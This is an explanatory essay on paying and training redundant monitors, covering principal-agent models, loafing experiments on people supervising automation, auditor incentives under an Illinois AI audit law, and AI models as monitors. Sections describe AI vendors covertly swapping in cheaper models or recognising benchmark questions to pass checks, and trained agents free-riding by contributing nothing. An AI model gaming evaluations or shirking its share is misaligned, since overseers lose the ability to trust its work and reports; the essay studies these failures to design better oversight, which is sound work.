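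The cost of inspection can wipe out the principal's entire gain. In another of their examples, good work costs the agent 1 and is worth 2 to the principal, the first result is uninformative, and a second opinion costs 1. The work would create a surplus of 1, but the principal has to pay for the opinion and cover the agent's cost, so it ends up with nothing. In the standard model without inspection, the principal can always secure some fraction of the surplus by paying the agent a share of the reward.

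Saig and colleagues apply the same framework to providers of language models, who can shirk by secretly substituting a cheaper model for the one the customer is paying for. They show that the best contract is easy to find if the provider has only a few models to choose from. The best contract for getting the provider to use its most expensive model is also easy to find if the two evaluations are independent and better results point to better models. In that case, the company needs to pay for only one combination of results, such as a pass on every test in both rounds.

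With many possible actions and related evaluations, guaranteeing any fixed share of the best profit is NP-hard. The proof uses a long list of ways to cheat, each of which either of two inspections would reveal. The company wants the fewest inspections that together expose every way to cheat, and finding them is a standard hard problem in graph theory.

Saig and colleagues propose two restrictions to keep random inspections from leading to huge, rare payments. The first is that the company can't commit to how often it will inspect, so it inspects at random only if the pay it expects to save equals the cost of inspecting. This also addresses Pollrich's objection. The second is that an inspection can lower the payment but never raise it. Under either restriction, a best contract exists, and random inspection never costs more than a fixed policy and sometimes costs less.

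The tests of adaptive contracts used existing benchmark results to calculate what each contract would have cost and achieved, so no real provider responded to the payments. The first test used answers to 805 questions by three OpenAI models, of which GPT-4o was the most expensive. The cheap signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the expensive one was a person's comparison with a reference answer. Under the best adaptive contract, the customer pays $0.03 for a long answer without further inspection, but inspects short answers and pays $0.47 for those that beat the reference. If a winning answer is worth $2, this contract makes GPT-4o the provider's best choice and gives the customer $1.00 per answer, 14% more than the best contract that doesn't adapt.

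The second experiment used 500 programming problems and six models, with two initial tests of the code and up to eight more. When tests are cheap, the best policy is to run the extra ones if the code passes both initial tests. When tests cost more, the best policy is to run the extra ones only if the code fails both, and when they cost more still, not to run them at all. A model that usually succeeds fails both initial tests less often than it passes both, so running extra tests only after two failures requires fewer of them.

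All three papers study a single agent, so they don't cover how to divide inspections among redundant monitors. Their results apply best when a company buys its monitoring from one vendor.

### Letting monitors report on one another

Colleagues often know more about who is working than the company does. In Park and Song's scheme, each worker can watch the others at a cost and may obtain proof that one of them shirked. The company promises a large bonus for such proof, payable only if the project succeeds. A worker who suspects a colleague of shirking then wants both to watch that colleague and to work, since the bonus depends on success. Shirking becomes a bad choice whatever the others do, so everyone works and nobody needs to watch.

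In the earlier example with two tasks that both had to succeed, ruling out the bad equilibrium raised total bonuses from 4 to 6. With the reporting bonus, ordinary bonuses totalling slightly more than 4 are enough. Suppose each worker's ordinary bonus is 2.1, watching costs 0.5, and a worker who watches a shirker obtains proof half the time. A reporting bonus just over 21 is then enough to deter both from shirking. That is about ten times the ordinary bonus, but the company never expects to pay it.

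Park and Song's scheme saves almost nothing when monitors are redundant. Nobody watches when everyone is expected to work, so a reviewer who secretly skims runs no risk of being reported. Park and Song prove that the ordinary bonus therefore can't fall below the cost of effort divided by the marginal contribution. Their scheme removes only the extra pay that rules out bad equilibria, and redundant monitors need almost none of that, so three reviewers would still cost 63 unless somebody did some checking.

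Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026), in *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, use the reports that workers produce anyway. Each worker has a question to investigate, with two possible answers, and related questions tend to have the same answer. Workers learn the right answer if they investigate and can only guess if they shirk. The principal knows the answer to one question and can pay the worker whose question is most closely related for reporting the same answer. That worker's report is then reliable enough to serve as the standard for the next worker, and so on down a chain.

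Suppose neighbouring questions have the same answer 80% of the time. The first worker's expected pay is 2.67 for an effort cost of 1. The second worker's question has the same answer as the principal's only 68% of the time, so paying them for agreeing with the principal would cost 3.78. Paying them for agreeing with the first worker's report instead costs 2.67.

The two workers could check each other, since each has information about the other's question. Ichihashi and colleagues show that this can reduce pay but allows an equilibrium in which both shirk because each expects the other to. In their chain, workers have to reason about everyone above them. The third works because the second does, and the second because the first does. Park and Song's scheme requires only two steps of reasoning, whatever the size of the team. Each worker sees that shirking isn't worthwhile, and then that colleagues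 will see it too.

The chain is cheapest when the workers' questions are closely related, so it pushes the company towards subjects it already understands. Ichihashi and colleagues suggest keeping assignments secret as a remedy. The company usually gives people widely spaced questions, but occasionally gives two of them nearly the same question and promises a large bonus for agreement. Since nobody knows when this has happened, everyone has a reason to work. This scheme also depends on rare, large payments.

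Agreement is a poor basis for pay when faults are rare. If one release in 100 is faulty, a reviewer who skims and always reports "no fault" agrees with a careful colleague 99.25% of the time, while one who reads agrees 99.63% of the time. The bonus for agreement would therefore have to be 267, and the company would pay it on almost every release. If it instead paid only when both reviewers reported the same fault, expected pay would fall back to 1 each. But a reviewer would then earn nothing for finding a fault that the colleague missed, even though the company hired a second reviewer to find such faults.

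## Evidence from people who monitor in parallel

The payment model predicts that people check less when a colleague is checking the same thing, because their own effort then changes the result less often. Psychologists have found in experiments that people put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone, which they call *social loafing*. Much of the evidence on monitoring comes from researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin, who study people supervising automated systems.

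### Two people watching one machine

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people, nearly all students, do three jobs in a simulated chemical plant. One was to check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data by opening two readings for each diagnosis while keeping up with the other two jobs. Some participants worked alone, while others believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses. The second group was told that only the team's performance counted, that an error found by either partner counted for both, and that neither would see what the other had found.

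This setup is almost exactly the OR rule with a pooled outcome, except that nobody could earn a bonus. Everyone received 15 euros or course credit, however much they checked.

| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.3 | 78% |
| One person with a partner | 84.6 | 59% |
| The two partners combined | 125.0 | 87% |
| Two independent people who each check as often as a lone person (calculated) | 137.0 | 95% |

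On average, a pair left 19 diagnoses unchecked, compared with 32 for a lone person and the 7 we would expect from a pair without loafing. Loafing therefore removed about half of the benefit of a second person. Cymek and her co-authors conclude that loafing can cancel the whole benefit, because the difference between the 112 diagnoses a lone person checked and the 125 a pair checked was not statistically significant. But an experiment with 36 people could easily miss a real gain.

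More worryingly, most of the pairs' lead disappeared within a 48-minute session. Pairs did better mainly in the first two of the twelve blocks. After that, lone participants checked more and partnered ones slightly less. The automation never made a mistake, so the experiment measured how much participants checked, not whether they caught errors.

In the two experiments in Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants who shared the task and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. This loss is surprisingly large, because if partners miss failures independently and each finds 25% fewer, the pair should still beat a lone person unless the lone person finds at least 89% of failures. Either the lone participants were that good, the partners tended to miss the same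 failures, or the experiments were too small to detect the pairs' advantage.

Other participants in Cymek's study also had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. They checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and their teams did have an advantage. This supports the earlier conclusion that a company gains a lot from knowing who found what. Cymek describes the feedback as information about performance, so individual results may matter to people even without a bonus.

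Earlier studies had similar results but left unclear how teams compare with individuals. As Cymek and colleagues recount, Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that two people made as many errors with an automated system as one, but they didn't measure how much each person checked. Domeinski and colleagues in 2007 and Manzey and colleagues in 2013 did, and found that people with a partner checked less. But people working alone in those studies performed so close to the maximum that teams had little room to do better.

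Cymek and colleagues cite a 2004 calculation by Sagan in which loafing grows with crew size until the crew is less reliable than one operator. If a lone operator catches 90% of faults and each added colleague lowers everyone's detection rate by 15 percentage points, two operators together catch 93.8%, three catch 93.6%, four catch 90.8% and five catch 83.2%. The experiments above used pairs, so they don't show whether loafing grows this fast.

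### Checking after a robot

The second monitor may also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards in return for course credit. Half worked alone. The other half received images on which a robot appeared to have already marked the defects, although its inspection was simulated. The robot's marks covered every defect in the first three-quarters of the images but missed five defects in the last quarter.

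The analysis covered 42 participants. Those working alone found 4.23 of these five defects on average, while those working after the robot found 3.30. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06, so the evidence for a difference is only moderate.

The second check was still useful despite this loss. The robot alone missed 5 of the 96 defects, and a person alone missed about 19. Assuming participants left the robot's correct marks in place, the robot and a person together missed 1.7. They would have missed about 0.8 if the person had searched as well as someone working alone, so the drop in attention roughly doubled the number of missed defects.

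The two groups searched for the same amount of time and uncovered about the same area of each board, roughly 90%. Both also reported putting in a lot of effort. Cymek and her co-authors suspect that people still looked at the boards when they worked after the robot, but processed less of what they saw.

This is a problem for the random checks of effort described earlier. A company that logged time and mouse movements would have seen nothing wrong with the people who missed more defects, and would have had to plant defects to notice the difference.

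The experiment can't show that sharing the task caused the drop. Those who followed the robot had looked through 240 images without finding an unmarked defect, so they had good reason to expect nothing from another search. Someone working alone on boards with very few defects might become inattentive in the same way. The payment model doesn't distinguish these cases either, because a reliable colleague and a rare fault both reduce the chance that effort changes the result. A person working alone could find about 77 defects in a session, while one working after the robot could add only about 4. If the company paid only for defects the robot had missed, it would need a bonus per defect about 18 times as large to give the same reward for the session.

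### How much the payment model explains

At least some of the loafing seems to depend on whether a person's own contribution will be visible. In Cymek's 2018 experiments, individual feedback restored checking without making the machine or the partner less reliable. Fatigue can't explain the difference between people with and without partners in the chemical-plant experiment, because both groups worked equally long and the people working alone checked more as time went on. Trust in the automation can't explain the difference by itself either, since both groups supervised the same system.

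However, the participants can't be modelled as caring only about money. If they had, they would have checked nothing on a flat fee, but those who worked alone checked 78% of the diagnoses, so they must have cared about doing the job well.

We can adapt the model by supposing that people value a catch and that the nuisance of a check varies from moment to moment, uniformly between zero and some maximum. Someone who makes 78% of the checks when alone would then make only 44% with a partner who reasons the same way, because a check matters only when the partner skips the same diagnosis. Together they would cover 68%, less than one person alone. The real participants made 59% of the checks and covered 87% together, so they relied on each other considerably less than this model predicts. Different assumptions about the nuisance would give different figures, but adding a monitor without changing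 the incentives can, in theory, reduce the number of faults caught.

The circumstances in which people loaf fit the model better. *Lean back or lean in?* summarises a 1993 review by Karau and Williams, which found more loafing when nobody can evaluate individual contributions, when the task seems unimportant, when a co-worker performs well and when contributions are redundant. The last two conditions both lower a monitor's marginal contribution. In a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey, two people inspected chemical products one after the other. When the first inspector was almost error-free, the second gradually checked less and missed more defects than someone working alone.

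The model also predicts that people work harder when they learn that a partner is weak, which psychologists call *social compensation*. With a bonus of 10, one of our three reviewers skims if both colleagues read, but reads if one of them skims. An employer that tells monitors how good their colleagues are may therefore get more effort from those with weak colleagues and less from those with strong ones.

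*Lean back or lean in?* describes a 2020 study in which Onnasch and Panayotidis had people put cotton balls into gift bags, either alone or with a person or robot contributing to the same box. Performance was the same in all conditions. The researchers suggested that their measures weren't sensitive enough, or that participants didn't really feel part of a team. The payment model gives another reason to expect no difference. The work isn't redundant, because each filled bag adds one to the total whatever the partner does.

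The monitoring experiments varied who else was checking but not how much a catch was worth to the participants, so they don't test the model's prediction that the required bonus grows geometrically with team size. A direct test would pay people for catches, alone and in pairs, and find the smallest bonus in each case that makes them check with the same care. If each person catches three-quarters of faults, the model predicts that the bonus must be four times as large for a pair as for someone working alone.

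Goerg, Kube and Zultan tested a related part of the theory in *Treating Equals Unequally* (2010), a laboratory experiment on team pay. They found that unequal rewards can increase effort by making it easier for a team to coordinate, and that the effect depends strongly on how the members' efforts combine. This supports Winter's point that the right pay depends on the kind of team, but it doesn't show how much a company should pay redundant monitors.

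### People who oversee AI agents

The students made checks lasting a few seconds, for less than two hours, with little at stake. A professional reviewing an AI agent's code may spend an afternoon on one change and has a reputation to protect, which should reduce loafing. However, *Lean back or lean in?* suggests that loafing may be weaker in a laboratory than at work, because participants know that someone is studying them. The effect probably has the same direction in AI oversight, but there is little reason to expect the same 25% loss.

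Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, write that researchers don't yet understand the conditions for effective human oversight of AI. They recommend dividing oversight among several people, each with explicit and distinct responsibilities. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist might correct individual AI reports, a developer might watch for declining accuracy over many patients, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to retrain the model.

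Dividing the work in this way gives each person less opportunity to rely on someone else's effort, but it can also remove redundancy. Gaube and colleagues mention an arrangement in which an operator monitors individual outputs and an expert reviews borderline cases. If the expert sees only the cases that the operator passes on, the two no longer follow the OR rule, because a fault that looks routine to the operator never reaches the expert.

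People can also loaf when the AI's recommendation is the only other opinion. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues call it *algorithmic loafing* when people follow a machine's recommendations without engaging with them. They describe how this might arise and consider it most dangerous in high-stakes work that needs human judgement.

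Reviewers who check too little aren't necessarily biased or complacent. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, workers who judge the AI correctly can still verify less than their employer would like, because they do the work of checking but don't share all of the employer's losses. A slightly better AI, or a slightly less able worker, can abruptly switch the worker's best choice from doing a task by hand to delegating it entirely. A laboratory result at one level of AI reliability may therefore be a poor guide to how people will check the next version of an agent. Training reviewers to recognise complacency won't help if they are already responding sensibly to their incentives.

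### Why auditors can't earn a bonus for what they find

Many organisations pay outsiders to check on them, and the law may forbid the payments that the model recommends. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), a law signed on July 6, 2026, makes Illinois the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers' safety practices. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

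The developer hires and pays the auditor. The law prohibits the developer from making any payment depend on the audit's results, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* both describe these restrictions.

There are good reasons for such a rule. In the OR model the principal wants monitors to find faults, but a developer may prefer its auditor to find nothing. If the developer could pay extra for a favourable report, the auditor could earn the bonus by checking carelessly and reporting no faults. If the bonus were for each breach reported, the auditor could profit by reporting doubtful ones.

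That danger is greater when findings are hard to confirm. The industry group TechNet objected to the audits because they would require private companies to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

But the fee rule also removes the only incentive to work in the model, which is that a monitor earns more after a catch than otherwise, because an auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. A higher flat fee may attract better auditors, but it gives them no financial reason to look harder.

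The developer can still pay for observable work. Skadden notes that auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. If these specify which records to inspect and which controls to test, a second firm could repeat a random sample of the work, and the developer could withhold part of the fee if the auditor had skipped something. This payment would depend on what the auditor did and not on its verdict, so it is probably compatible with the rule, though lawyers would have to confirm that. The circuit-board experiment suggests a limit, because an auditor can open every file without reading it carefully.

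Reputation can supply a second incentive. Suppose one developer in ten is in breach, a careful audit finds three breaches in four at an effort cost of 1, an auditor who skims finds none, and half of all missed breaches come to light later. A careful audit prevents an embarrassing discovery in 3.75% of cases, so it is worthwhile if such a discovery would cost the auditor at least 26.7 in future business. The threat of losing that business acts like the fines that limited liability ruled out, since an established firm has future profits to lose.

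Hiring two auditors would weaken this incentive. If the two worked independently and shared the blame for a missed breach, each would have to face a loss of 106.7, four times as much. Making each auditor solely responsible for a separate part of the developer's work would avoid this problem, but neither would then catch the other's mistakes.

Reputation can also discourage auditors from finding breaches. Suppose a developer that receives a bad report hires someone else the next year, and the auditor loses 10 in profit. Careful work now takes effort and carries a 7.5% chance of losing the client, so it is worthwhile only if the loss from a missed breach is at least 46.7. The fee rule doesn't obviously prevent a developer from replacing an auditor it finds too strict.

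This makes the choice of auditor important. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, told CBS News that both small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work. A small firm with only one or two AI developers as clients would be hurt by losing either. A large accounting firm depends less on any single developer and has more business at risk if it misses a problem.

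The incentive to work also depends on how often missed breaches come to light. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists whistleblower protections and a duty to report critical safety incidents among the law's provisions. If these raise the share of missed breaches that become public from 50% to 90%, the loss needed to make a lone auditor work falls from 26.7 to 14.8, before counting any risk of losing the client.

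Even a careful auditor may not find faults in an AI system. DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit as a check of whether the developer complies with the law's section on safety frameworks, the documents that explain how developers assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The auditor may confirm that a company ran every test in its framework without learning whether those tests would catch a dangerous model. The developer, or the outside evaluators it hires, still has to monitor the system for faults.

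## AI models as the monitors

The payment model assumes a monitor that dislikes effort and wants money. An AI model has no use for money, so how the theory applies depends on who runs the monitor. A vendor that sells monitoring wants money and can cut costs where the company can't see. If the company trains its own monitors, it doesn't have to pay them, and the incentive becomes a reward signal that the company can set at any level.

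### When the vendor can swap the model

As in the work on adaptive contracts, the vendor shirks by secretly substituting a cheaper model. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, blame the usual practice of charging a fixed rate per token (a short piece of text), whichever model produced it. If the vendor diverted just 5% of requests to the cheaper model, the customer would probably attribute the worse answers to chance. They propose pay-for-performance contracts, in which the customer evaluates each output automatically, for example by running tests on generated code, and pays according to the result. Limited liability still applies, since vendors don't pay customers for bad answers.

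Suppose a vendor's strong model costs it 1 per release and catches 75% of faults, while a cheap model costs 0.1 and catches 60%. Every release again contains a fault. Switching to the cheap model saves the vendor 0.9 and reduces its chance of a bonus by 15 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least 0.9 / 0.15 = 6. The company's expected payment is then 4.5, compared with 1 for a lone reviewer who caught nothing when skimming. It is harder to deter a vendor from using a cheap model that works fairly well than to deter a reviewer from skimming, because the cheap model reduces the chance of a bonus by less.

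With two such vendors, redundancy raises the bonus to 24 and total expected pay to 45. The company might do better to buy the cheap model openly. Two cheap monitors that miss independently catch 84% of faults for total expected pay of 0.7, so they catch more than one strong monitor and are cheaper. They still catch more if they see exactly the same thing up to 37.5% of the time.

These figures assume that the company knows the vendor's costs, which vendors tend to keep private. Saig and colleagues therefore design contracts that work for any costs up to a known limit. They show that the best such contract is equivalent to a statistical test of whether the output came from the strong model. The lowest expected payment is

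b / (1 − ρ)

where b is the most the vendor could save by switching. The ratio ρ is the chance that the cheaper model passes the test, divided by the chance that the strong one does. In the example ρ is 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8. If the company knows only that the saving is at most 1, it has to pay 5 on average instead of 4.5.

Saig and colleagues estimated what such contracts would cost, using published benchmark scores and estimated energy costs for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and CodeLlama models. Not knowing the vendor's costs raised the payment by about 15% on two sets of programming problems. The easier set needed the larger payment because the strong model's lead over the others was smaller there. The study did not test how real vendors would respond to the contracts.

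The company could also try to identify the model it is getting. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why this is hard for a customer who sees only the text. A vendor can run a compressed version of the right model, divert random requests to another model, or recognise benchmark questions and answer only those with the advertised model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares a service's answers with a "fingerprint" of the model it claims to run. The method, tried on 16 models from ten families, also estimates what share of requests a service diverts.

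Even an unreliable test of this kind would be valuable. If the company has a 25% chance of detecting the cheap model on any release and withholds the bonus when it does, the bonus for a lone vendor falls from 6 to 3. With two vendors, total expected pay falls from 45 to about 6.4.

### Choosing a model and a token budget

A vendor that runs the right model can still let it think too little. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study an agent that secretly chooses both a model and the number of tokens to spend. More tokens improve the output, but by less and less, up to a ceiling that depends on the model. The principal pays the agent a share, α, of the value of the output. Once the agent has chosen its best number of tokens, quality is

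M × (1 − τ / α)

where M is the model's ceiling and τ is the share below which running it isn't worthwhile. Each doubling of the share buys the same number of extra tokens.

Suppose a catch is worth 100, so a 20% share is a bonus of 20. A strong model can catch at most 90% of faults and is worth running only if the bonus is above 4. A cheap model can catch at most 60% and is worth running only if the bonus is above 1. The formulas then give the following results.

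| Bonus after a catch | Model the vendor chooses | Catch rate | Company's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | cheap | 54% | 48.6 |
| 20 | cheap | 57% | 45.6 |
| 25 | cheap | 57.6% | 43.2 |
| 26 | strong | 76.2% | 56.4 |
| 40 | strong | 81% | 48.6 |

If the vendor had to use the strong model, the company would do best with a bonus of 20, which would give it a profit of 57.6. But the vendor prefers the cheap model at that bonus, and switches only when the bonus reaches about 26. Just below that level, raising the bonus barely increases the catch rate, so a company that tried 10, 20 and 25 might wrongly conclude that vendors don't respond to bonuses.

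Redundancy can make the strong model too expensive to incentivise. If another monitor already catches three-quarters of the faults, this vendor's choice of model affects the outcome only a quarter as often, and the bonus needed for the vendor to choose the strong model rises to about 104, which is more than the catch is worth.

Sreenivas and Larson also allow for reasoning models that must generate many tokens before their accuracy rises above zero. Those tokens are a fixed cost, which raises the share needed to make a model worth using. They fitted their curves to six pairs of openly available models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. In simulations, a principal and an agent that learned by trial and error came close to the contract and choices predicted by the theory.

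### When the company trains the monitors

Now suppose the company trains the monitors itself by *reinforcement learning*. This method runs a model many times, scores each run with a number called the reward, and makes the behaviour that earned higher rewards more likely. Giving a monitor a reward of 64/3 costs no more than giving it 1. A reward can also be negative, so limited liability doesn't apply, and there are no rents. The company pays only for computation. If computation costs 1 per monitor and a catch is worth 200, the company would like to run four monitors, the same number as if it could see effort.

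When the monitors are AI models, the difficulty is learning rather than pay. Suppose each monitor receives a reward of 1 if the team catches the fault and 0 if it doesn't. A monitor can learn that reading is better than skimming only because its average reward is higher when it reads, and this difference is its marginal contribution. The reward also varies for reasons the monitor doesn't control. If the team catches the fault with probability t, the variance of the reward is t(1 − t).

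Averaging over n runs divides this variance by n. For the difference to stand out, its square has to be large compared with what remains, so the number of runs has to grow in proportion to

t(1 − t) / (marginal contribution)²

The table below shows the results for the original monitors. The fourth column gives how many reading runs and how many skimming runs are needed for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. The calculation includes the extra variation in the team's result when one monitor skims.

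| Monitors | Added by each one's effort | t(1 − t) / (marginal contribution)² | Runs needed of each kind | Expected pay, each, if they worked for money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.33 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/16 | 1.7 | 28 | 5 |
| 3 | 3/64 | 7 | 135 | 21 |
| 4 | 3/256 | 28 | 561 | 85 |

The third column is always exactly a third of the last because, for monitors that miss independently, the measure equals expected pay per unit of effort cost multiplied by (1 − d) / (d − g), which is 1/3 here. Each extra monitor therefore makes training slower and hired monitors more expensive by the same factor, roughly four.

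A few hundred runs would be manageable, but a monitor has more than one decision to learn. It decides which files to open, which tests to run and when to stop, and it receives one reward for all of these decisions. A survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), notes that training a team requires dividing credit among the agents as well as over time. The number of runs needed also grows quickly with the size of the team. Ten monitors would need more than two million runs of each kind just to settle whether to read.

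### Why a larger reward doesn't help

When monitors work for money, the company can make a third reviewer read by raising the bonus. For an AI model, multiplying the training reward by ten makes the difference in reward between reading and skimming ten times as large, but it also makes the random variation ten times as large. The variance and the squared difference both grow a hundredfold, so the number of runs needed to detect the difference stays the same.

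The size of the reward does matter if the company also penalises computation, a natural way to stop monitors from thinking forever. Suppose the penalty for reading is 0.05 and the shared reward for a catch is 1. In a team of two, each monitor gains 0.19 from reading, which exceeds the penalty, so both should learn to read. In a team of three, each gains only 0.047, which is less than the penalty, so one should learn to skim. Raising the reward to 10 fixes this and costs the company nothing, but the monitors still need just as many runs to learn that reading is worthwhile.

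Changing which events earn a reward helps much more. If one release in 100 is faulty and the team earns a reward for each catch, most of the variation comes from whether there was a fault to catch, and the measure for a team of three rises from 7 to about 44,000. If the company instead gives no reward for a catch and a penalty for each incident, the measure is about 711. Missed faults are stronger evidence about effort than catches are, and training lets the company use that evidence as fully as it likes.

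The company can do better still by choosing the training releases. If it plants a fault in every one, the measure returns to 7. It then has to add some sound releases and penalise false alarms, or the monitors may learn to flag everything.

### Giving each monitor its own credit

Researchers who train teams of artificial agents faced this problem long before language models. Around 2000, Kagan Tumer, David Wolpert and colleagues developed one answer, the *difference reward*. It gives each agent the team's result minus the result the team would have had without that agent. A monitor in an OR team therefore earns 1 only when it catches a fault that all the others miss.

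In a workplace, the company couldn't calculate each monitor's contribution from the pooled outcome. When training AI monitors, it can record every monitor's report or rerun the team with one monitor removed, so it is limited to the pooled outcome only if it chooses not to collect this information.

In a team of three redundant monitors, however, a plain difference reward only reduces the number of runs from 135 to about 81. It removes the variation caused by other monitors' catches, but a monitor still earns a reward in just three out of 64 releases. Rewarding each monitor for its own catches reduces the number of runs to two, whatever the size of the team.

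Rewarding monitors for their own catches encourages duplication. Suppose 80% of faults are of a common type that two monitors together already catch 15 times in 16. The other 20% are of a type that no monitor looks for. A third monitor can learn to catch three-quarters of either type. It makes three or four times as many catches if it learns the common type, but the team's catch rate then rises by only 3.75 percentage points, compared with 15 if it learns the neglected type. A difference reward encourages the monitor to learn the neglected type.

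The company can have both advantages if it uses more computation. It can run the other monitors many times on the same release, estimate how often they all miss the fault, and multiply the third monitor's reward for a catch by that figure. In the original example, a good enough estimate brings the number of runs back down to two, while the reward still favours faults that the others miss.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists two other classical methods, both from 2018. Foerster and colleagues used a *counterfactual baseline*. During training, a separate model called a critic learns to predict the team's reward from everyone's actions. The method compares the critic's prediction for the action an agent took with its average prediction for the actions the agent might have taken, keeping the other agents' actions the same. This removes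 much of the random variation if the critic is accurate. With three monitors, the critic itself has to learn the difference between catching 60 faults in 64 and catching 63.

Sunehag and colleagues used *value decomposition*, which treats the team's expected reward as a sum of values, one for each agent. Each agent can then improve its own part. But a redundant monitor's contribution depends on whether the other monitors are working. The first of two monitors adds 0.75 to the chance of a catch and the second adds 0.19. If training tries every combination equally often, the best-fitting sum assigns each about 0.47. That is enough to make both work, but both would also work if the penalty for computation were 0.3, when only one should.

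### Lazy agents in teams of language models

Many current methods for training teams of language models still use a shared reward. A survey published in May 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, describes several that reward every agent based on the team's result, and notes that one doesn't directly address free-riding.

Zhang and colleagues show what can go wrong in ReMA, a system in which one agent plans how to solve a mathematics problem and another carries out the reasoning. Both agents use the same model with different instructions, and only the final answer earns a reward. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's access to what that agent had written and checked how much the next step changed.

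Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the reasoning agent had much less afterwards. It often copied or summarised the plan, and sometimes wrote nothing. Accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. Telling the agents not to give trivial responses raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

The training method in effect penalised effort, though its designers did not intend it to. Zhang and colleagues trace part of the agents' laziness to the way the method divides the learning signal by the number of turns in the conversation. If a two-turn conversation and a four-turn one both reach the right answer, training reinforces each turn of the shorter one twice as strongly, all else being equal. Conversations in which one agent contributes nothing tend to be shorter, so training favours them.

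Removing the division helped but didn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reward steps that influence what comes next, averaging the influence of similar steps across many conversations to stabilise the estimate. They report that their full method reduces laziness and improves reasoning. Rewarding influence would be risky for monitors, because a false alarm can influence another monitor as much as a correct one. The ReMA agents also take turns working on one answer, so their laziness shows the danger of a shared reward but doesn't measure the effect of redundancy.

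*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines a shared reward with a payment based on the *Shapley value*, which is an agent's average marginal contribution over every order in which the agents could join the team. The three original monitors would each have a Shapley value of 21/64, seven times what each adds when the other two are reading. This gives a third monitor a stronger incentive to read, which may be too strong if its computation costs more than the extra catches are worth.

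### Choosing team size and rewards together

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, asks how many AI agents a principal should use and how strongly it should reward them. In his model, each agent chooses how much effort to put in, and the team's output is the sum of those efforts. The principal sees only a noisy measure of the total, and the noise grows faster than the size of the team. Agents dislike variation in their pay. Ray suggests that this might be true of a machine because a run of low payments could use up its budget and shut it down.

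His main result is that when conditions change, the principal should adjust the size of the team and keep each agent's reward the same. Suppose the variance of the noise grows with the square of the number of agents. Each agent's best reward per unit of team output is then half the price of that output. If measurement becomes four times as noisy, the principal should halve the team and keep the reward at half the price. If the team size were fixed, it would have to cut the reward to a fifth of the price.

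The reward stays constant only if the noise grows as a fixed power of team size. Otherwise it changes, but less than it would with a fixed team. Ray also adds a supervising agent that spends resources to make the measurement more accurate, and finds that the best supervisors should work with the best agents.

This result doesn't carry over to redundant monitors. Ray's agents each add the same amount whatever the others do, so an agent doesn't need a larger reward in a larger team. For the original reviewers, raising the value of a catch from 200 to 2,000 means hiring a third reviewer and quadrupling everyone's bonus. Ray's principal can also charge fixed fees. With ten agents and the half-price reward, it promises five times the value of the output and recovers the excess through fees charged in advance. Limited liability would rule out such fees for hired monitors, but in training they would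 only mean subtracting a constant from the reward.

*Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests contracts by training agents under each one, instead of solving for the best contract. In the paper's test, five agents harvest a resource and the principal can recruit up to five others to clean up, paid from a tax on the harvest. The best contract found used all five cleaners and a tax of 4%. It raised each harvester's return from about 30 to 50 and left the cleaners just above the minimum they would accept. A company could use the same approach for monitors whose detection rates it can't specify, but it would need another round of training for each contract it considered.

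### Do models respond to stated incentives?

A company that uses someone else's model can't choose the rewards used to train the model, but it can describe a payoff in the instructions. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) write in *Teaming Up with AI* that it is less clear how AI agents respond to incentives than how people do, and that the agents' responses depend on their training.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with a two-agent game. Each agent chooses among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and to do so it must pay a cost and give up a reward of its own. It can then post a warning. The team succeeds only if both agents choose correctly, so the game follows the AND rule.

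In the most controlled version, a script played the partner, and the model had to decide whether to check. Its instructions gave the cost of checking and the model's share of the team's reward. Checking always benefited the team, but it benefited the model only if its share was above 35% plus the cost. Each model made 3,015 decisions.

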